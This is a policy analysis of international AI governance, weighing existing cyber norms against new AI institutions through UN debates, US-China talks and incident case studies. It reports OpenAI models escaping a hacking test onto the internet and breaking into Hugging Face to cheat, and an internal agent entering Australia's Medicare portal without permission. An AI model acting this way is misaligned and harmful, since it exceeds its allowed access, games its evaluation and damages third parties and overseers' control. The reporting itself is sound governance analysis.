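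Supporters of inspections reply that inspectors could track the hardware instead of the software. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments develop the methods in advance. Other researchers point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. And once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, others can run the model with far less hardware than it took to train. Inspectors could therefore do more about the training of new models than about criminals' use of existing ones.

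Nuclear history also suggests that a state may reject international control if it would preserve a rival's lead. In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one study in Hatz's review, Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. China could likewise object to an AI inspectorate if the agreed limits kept American companies ahead. Hatz still thinks the nuclear analogy is useful, partly because past failures show what to avoid. That is a reason to study the IAEA, but it does not show that a copy of it would work for AI.

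The network of safety institutes has a more modest purpose. Oweke recounts that governments committed to it at the 2024 Seoul summit. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members are public institutes that test models. The Paris signatories want it to help make their test results comparable between countries. It requires no treaty, but it depends on national politics. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes by 2025, the year the summit series replaced "safety" with "action" in its title.

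Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it in July 2026 with its headquarters in Shanghai. Shortly before the launch, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. None of the established bodies combined membership open to any sovereign state with no test of political values and an agenda centred on development. The proposal scored only one out of five on whether it had a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership.

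The organization focuses on access to AI in poorer countries. Safety is among its stated principles, but the organization would be of little help to a government facing an AI-driven attack unless members give it further tasks. It also adds to the fragmentation that Chinese experts have criticised. A largely Chinese group of experts, co-led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, argued for a UN-centred system in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The same experts welcomed the proposed organization as a Chinese contribution.

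### Arrangements among the great powers

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. The two statements otherwise nearly match, and ChinaTechNews printed them together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

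The channel gives two capable adversaries the direct contact that Lewis finds missing from the cyber framework. If an agent running on American servers disrupted a Chinese port, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the two governments have not made clear which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. An official who has to decide during an emergency whether an incident qualifies may lose the hours in which a call would help. The channel also excludes other countries, even if the incident happens on their territory.

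Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

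On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The G20 includes the right governments, but it works by consensus and has no permanent staff to check what members do. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Until Britain and other countries pass such laws, the compact would be no more binding on companies than the cyber norms are.

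### Whether states would agree

The cyber talks are a reason to doubt that governments would agree on a strong new AI body. A former South Korean representative at those talks made this argument in Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps* (2024). By 2021–22, after years of slow progress, states struggled to agree even on administrative reports. The diplomat expected agreement on AI to be harder still, because governments see AI as critical to their competitiveness.

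The diplomat recommended adding AI rules to existing regulations, one field at a time, and gave car cybersecurity as an example. A technical forum under the UN Economic Commission for Europe took up the subject in 2018 and approved a regulation in 2020, which Japan and South Korea soon adopted. That approach could work for AI in cars or medical devices, where regulators already approve products, but it would not cover a general-purpose model that nobody has yet built into a product.

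Supporters of AI institutions can point out that the UN moved faster this time, with less than two years between the Global Digital Compact and the first Global Dialogue. But neither of the new bodies can bind anyone, which made them easier to agree on. Reaching common understandings at the second Dialogue, on 3–4 May 2027, will be harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that universal membership gives the forum legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

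Chesterman thinks major new institutions usually require a crisis, though he counts the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an example of swift action. If he is right, a strong AI agency is unlikely soon, but governments still have reason to design one now. Several historians of nuclear policy in Hatz's review found that radical proposals briefly became respectable after 1945. If an AI disaster created a similar opportunity, governments with a plan ready could make better use of it.

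Another forum would also add to the strain that the parallel cyber talks put on small states. Oweke answers that exclusive clubs will otherwise write the rules, and many developing countries want a say before they depend on technology and rules they did not help develop. That is a good reason to keep a UN forum on AI, but a weaker reason to add an inspectorate or another organization in Shanghai. Oweke adds that the coming review of the Compact could lead to talks on a legal instrument or end the UN's AI mandate.

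The most immediate obstacle is American opposition. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios telling a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He objected to bureaucracy and centralised control. In September he told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

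The United States opposes giving the UN or another central body powers over American companies, but it keeps such powers itself and accepts bilateral contacts. Within days of Kratsios's warning to the Security Council, the White House announced the dialogue and incident channel with China. The administration has also arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release, although Chesterman notes that this is voluntary and that the testing process is classified.

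Without the United States, other governments can still compare test results through the network of institutes, invite companies to sign commitments as they did in Paris, and require tests before a model enters their own markets. But they cannot inspect a laboratory in California or stop a training run in Texas unless the US government agrees.

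## Testing the two positions on recent incidents and state practice

In June 2026, an OpenAI AI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. In July, Hugging Face found OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had ordered either intrusion. Also in July, the members of the Global Mechanism held their first full debate on cyber threats. These events offer some evidence on three questions on which the two positions disagree: whether AI has changed the threat or only its speed, who is responsible for an act that no state intended, and which forum will take up the subject.

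### A new kind of threat or a faster one

The argument for relying on the cyber norms rests on the assumption that AI makes attacks faster and more frequent without changing their kind. Governments had reason to re-examine that assumption after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is markedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Canada's delegate at the July plenary cited a joint warning about frontier models from five countries' cybersecurity agencies, and said these models could find flaws by themselves, write code to exploit unknown ones and direct an attack through several stages. China's delegate, who named no company, said that the risk from AI had been theoretical until recently.

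The Hugging Face intrusion is a better test because it happened outside a laboratory. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, and it also used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion.

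Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. While taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, they found a way onto the internet, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the solutions, and broke in to look for material that would help them cheat. OpenAI's security staff noticed the activity, and Hugging Face's team stopped it at their end. Between the two announcements, an outsider could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or an intelligence service, which might have caused diplomatic tension if the victim had been a foreign ministry.

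OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes only the operator's speed and autonomy as new, and the individual moves as familiar. At the July roundtable, a representative of Hugging Face agreed with Singapore's Ponraj that AI mostly finds existing weaknesses faster.

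Part of this disagreement is about wording. Singapore's delegation told the plenary that AI was "fundamentally changing cyber operations", but explained the change in the same terms as Ponraj did. France said on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's announcement, that AI was not yet fundamentally altering the nature of attacks.

On the technical question, the evidence favours Singapore and France. To keep out an AI agent, a hospital needs mostly the same defences as before, but it has to apply them sooner. Speed alone can still make a procedure fail, however. Switzerland told the plenary that current models overwhelm many software providers, particularly maintainers of open-source software, so fixes may come too late.

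The Hugging Face case was new in that no person intended to attack the company. Rice and Lindsey Curtet's premise still looks sound for deliberate attacks, but not for a model that breaks into another company's servers to do well in a test. Two incidents involving one developer's internal models, with limited known damage, are a weak basis for a separate regime. Most of what governments described in July was still people using better tools to carry out deliberate attacks, but loss of control can no longer be dismissed as hypothetical.

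### Who answers for the Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November 2026 the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, lacking the usual safeguards of the company's public models, is researching medical spending. It fails to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then enters the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
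- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident internally, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the flaw exists.
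- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have now heard, nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September while he was in New York for the General Assembly. He said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI had also found no evidence of access to patient records. Investigators were still working out what else the agent had accessed, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

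The norm on territory is the natural one to apply first to the United States, but it covers only what a state knowingly allows. No public evidence suggests that the American government knew of the breach in June, and the agent had finished long before Australia could have complained. Even if it had received prompt notice, the American government could have replied that the norm does not cover a private company's research agent.

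Switzerland read the norm more widely at the plenary, saying that states should also take appropriate measures to prevent non-state actors on their territory from carrying out cyberattacks. Its delegate was talking about politically motivated hackers. If this reading also covered OpenAI, it would mean that the United States should have some rule requiring AI companies to contain their agents.

The norms are more useful after the breach. Under the norms on cooperation, Australia could ask the United States to help it obtain OpenAI's records of what the agent did. The request would be stronger if Australia treated the portal as critical infrastructure or if the breach were a crime. But treating a website of spending statistics as critical infrastructure seems hard to justify, and whether the breach was a crime may depend on whether anyone intended it.

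Under the norms, Australia should also protect its critical systems and encourage people to report flaws. Services Australia had an address for such reports, and OpenAI used it, but it was a poor way to learn of an intrusion that had already happened. The news then took more than a week to reach the officials who coordinate a national response. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, likewise describes gaps in Australia's cyber defences. Better practice in Canberra would have saved several days, but 83 days had already passed between the breach and OpenAI's email.

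An AI regime could deal with those 83 days more directly by placing duties on the company. If developers had been required to notify an affected government within three days of discovering an intrusion by one of their agents, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. That rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, so the regime would also need to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. It could also require them to keep agents without normal safeguards off the open internet.

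Pre-release testing, the measure governments discuss most, would probably not have helped because the agent was internal. Laws on which products companies may sell have the same limit. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and could apply it to any developer with Australian customers, but preventing a similar incident would require the law to cover the developer's internal work abroad. Australia would then need either American cooperation or a company that values the Australian market enough to comply.

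If the agent had deleted records or stopped payments to patients, Australia would have wanted compensation, but neither set of arrangements settles who would pay it. The cyber norms contain no procedure for claims against a company, and most of the proposed AI bodies would only test models, share information or monitor compliance. International law generally holds a state responsible for a private company's conduct only if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its control, so a claim against the United States would probably fail. Australia could sue OpenAI in a domestic court, but the company might point out that the agency had left the flaw in place.

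Albanese treated the company as the responsible party. According to Hollingworth, he told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He also used the occasion to press for international action on AI (Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law*, 2026). In his own speech to the Assembly, President Trump rejected joint efforts to rein in the technology (AAP News' *'Wait and see'*).

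Two months earlier, Australia's delegation had told the Global Mechanism that international law, the norms and the other existing tools were "well placed" to help states meet cyber threats. Its speaker discussed AI at some length as a tool that criminals and hostile states use. The Australian government did not yet know that an AI agent had entered a government system the month before.

### What states said about AI in July

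Most delegations that spoke about threats at the plenary mentioned AI, but they differed much more over what the Mechanism should do about it. The table gives ten of the positions recorded in the United Nations transcripts of 20 and 21 July.

| Delegation | On AI | What it wanted from the Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | New models exploit unknown flaws almost as soon as someone discovers them | Practical exchanges, for instance on protecting health care |
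| France | Attacks are faster, and access to the strongest models is unequal | Closer study of how the voluntary norms apply |
| Switzerland | Attackers can run sophisticated or even autonomous operations | A common understanding of the risks, without new norms for AI |
| United States | No mention in its statement on threats | Implementation of the eleven norms and no binding agreement |
| Russia | AI suppliers work for armed forces and intelligence agencies | Discussion of the "militarization of the private sector" |
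| China | Powerful new models have made the risk real | Support for global standards and a system for testing large models |
| Türkiye | General-purpose models put advanced capabilities within reach of criminals and terrorists | Possible voluntary norms for developing powerful models, and sharing of information on AI incidents |
| Mexico | Models, their data and their suppliers need protection | A response that draws on all five pillars |
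| Algeria | The digital divide could become a security divide | Coordinated action on the most pressing threats |
| South Africa | AI has greatly increased the scale and frequency of attacks | AI-driven threats on the agenda for December |

These positions only partly match the choice between cyber norms and a separate regime. Switzerland comes closest to supporting the norms alone. Its delegate argued that they were not written for any particular technology and are broad enough for AI. China and Türkiye brought ideas into the cyber forum that are usually part of the case for AI institutions. China did not say that the Mechanism itself should run the tests, but it objected to leaving governance to companies and small groups of countries, and it described work on AI in the Mechanism as a responsibility rather than an option.

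The United States said that the Mechanism would succeed by building on existing consensus, "not by searching for gaps that do not exist". That is hard to reconcile with Rice and Lindsey Curtet's method, in which governments look for gaps before choosing a framework. Russia emphasized legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB (2026), a Russian information-security association. Iran wanted states to deal with the threats they had already identified before adding new ones. Any of these governments can block the others' proposals, so new guidance on the existing norms is probably the most that the Mechanism could agree on soon. Even that would require the United States to accept that the norms need clarifying.

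Several delegations warned against duplicating other UN work. New Zealand wanted the Mechanism to confine itself to what AI means for cybersecurity, and Israel made a similar point. Estonia, whose ambassador had just co-chaired the Global Dialogue, said the Mechanism was not a place to negotiate rules on AI governance but should not ignore AI's effect on cyber threats. Brazil was more worried about talks outside the UN and wanted discussions of AI and cybersecurity now held among like-minded countries to move into the Mechanism, where every state can take part.

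Avoiding duplication makes sense only if another forum is doing the work. At the roundtable that same week, Persi Paoli said that the Global Dialogue had avoided international security. An incident like the Medicare breach could therefore go unaddressed in both forums. Cyber diplomats may see a company's duty to contain its agents as AI governance, while delegates to the Dialogue may see an intrusion into a foreign government's systems as a security matter.

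### The dispute over outside experts

Either forum would need people who understand how AI agents behave, but the Mechanism has had trouble admitting them. According to the UN transcript, a speaker for youth organisations told the 22 July session that states had objected to more than 60 organisations without giving reasons. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, said that many groups working on the issues had been excluded. Fourteen organisations asked to speak and got four minutes each. They included the body that coordinates internet domain names, an association of incident-response teams and several digital rights groups, but no developer of frontier AI.

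Italy complained that Russia had blocked four organisations. Estonia, with EU support, objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies and published its reasons, accusing the company of supporting Russian cyber operations. China defended strict limits. Its delegate said states should choose the topics first and then find experts to suit them, and that anyone who wanted to hear from campaign groups could meet them in another room of the building.

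Estonia and Latvia arranged a side event that week with Oxford Information Labs on frontier AI and cyber threats. Such events let interested diplomats learn from specialists, but the governments most suspicious of outside experts can stay away. Egypt, which does not oppose the consensus rule, called a discussion of threats without a suitable pool of experts "a waste of time".

The Chair has since created such a pool for the thematic groups. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary prepared with AI tools, the first group will take up emerging threats and the effects of technological developments on critical infrastructure. AI easily fits that description. The group's two co-facilitators, one from Australia and one from Egypt, serve in a personal capacity. The Australian will help run the discussion less than three months after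 the Australian government disclosed the breach.

### Proposals to link the tracks

The channel Persi Paoli suggested between the Mechanism and the Global Dialogue would be the simplest link. Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador already connects the two, since she chairs the Mechanism and co-chaired the Dialogue in July. Switzerland said at the plenary that it was counting on her to keep them from overlapping. But that connection will last only as long as her appointments, and a regular exchange could continue after she leaves. For example, the Mechanism's thematic group might send the Dialogue a short account of incidents in which no state or criminal was behind the intrusion, and ask what developers could do to prevent them. Türkiye's call for closer coherence with AI governance efforts suggests that at least one government would welcome this.

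Another proposal would give the Scientific Panel a role in standardising threat data. The July statements show why that might help. Albania counted more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026 but only nine confirmed incidents. Poland counted about 682,000 reports and nearly 273,000 incidents in 2025, while Australia's cyber agency responded to just over 1,200 incidents in a year. These governments are evidently counting different things, and none of the figures shows how many attacks involved AI. Without comparable numbers, states cannot determine how much AI has increased the threat.

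The Panel could recommend common categories, such as whether a person directed an agent and how long the developer took to notice. It would depend on companies and governments for the data, and it would have to leave out military incidents. The categories would still be useful to both forums, and states could adopt them without deciding which forum should make the rules.

The Paris Peace Forum is working outside the UN to connect the AI and cyber communities through its INTAiC network. Such a network can invite companies and researchers whom a single government could keep out of the Mechanism's plenary. It cannot commit governments to anything, so its ideas would still need a state willing to present them in New York.
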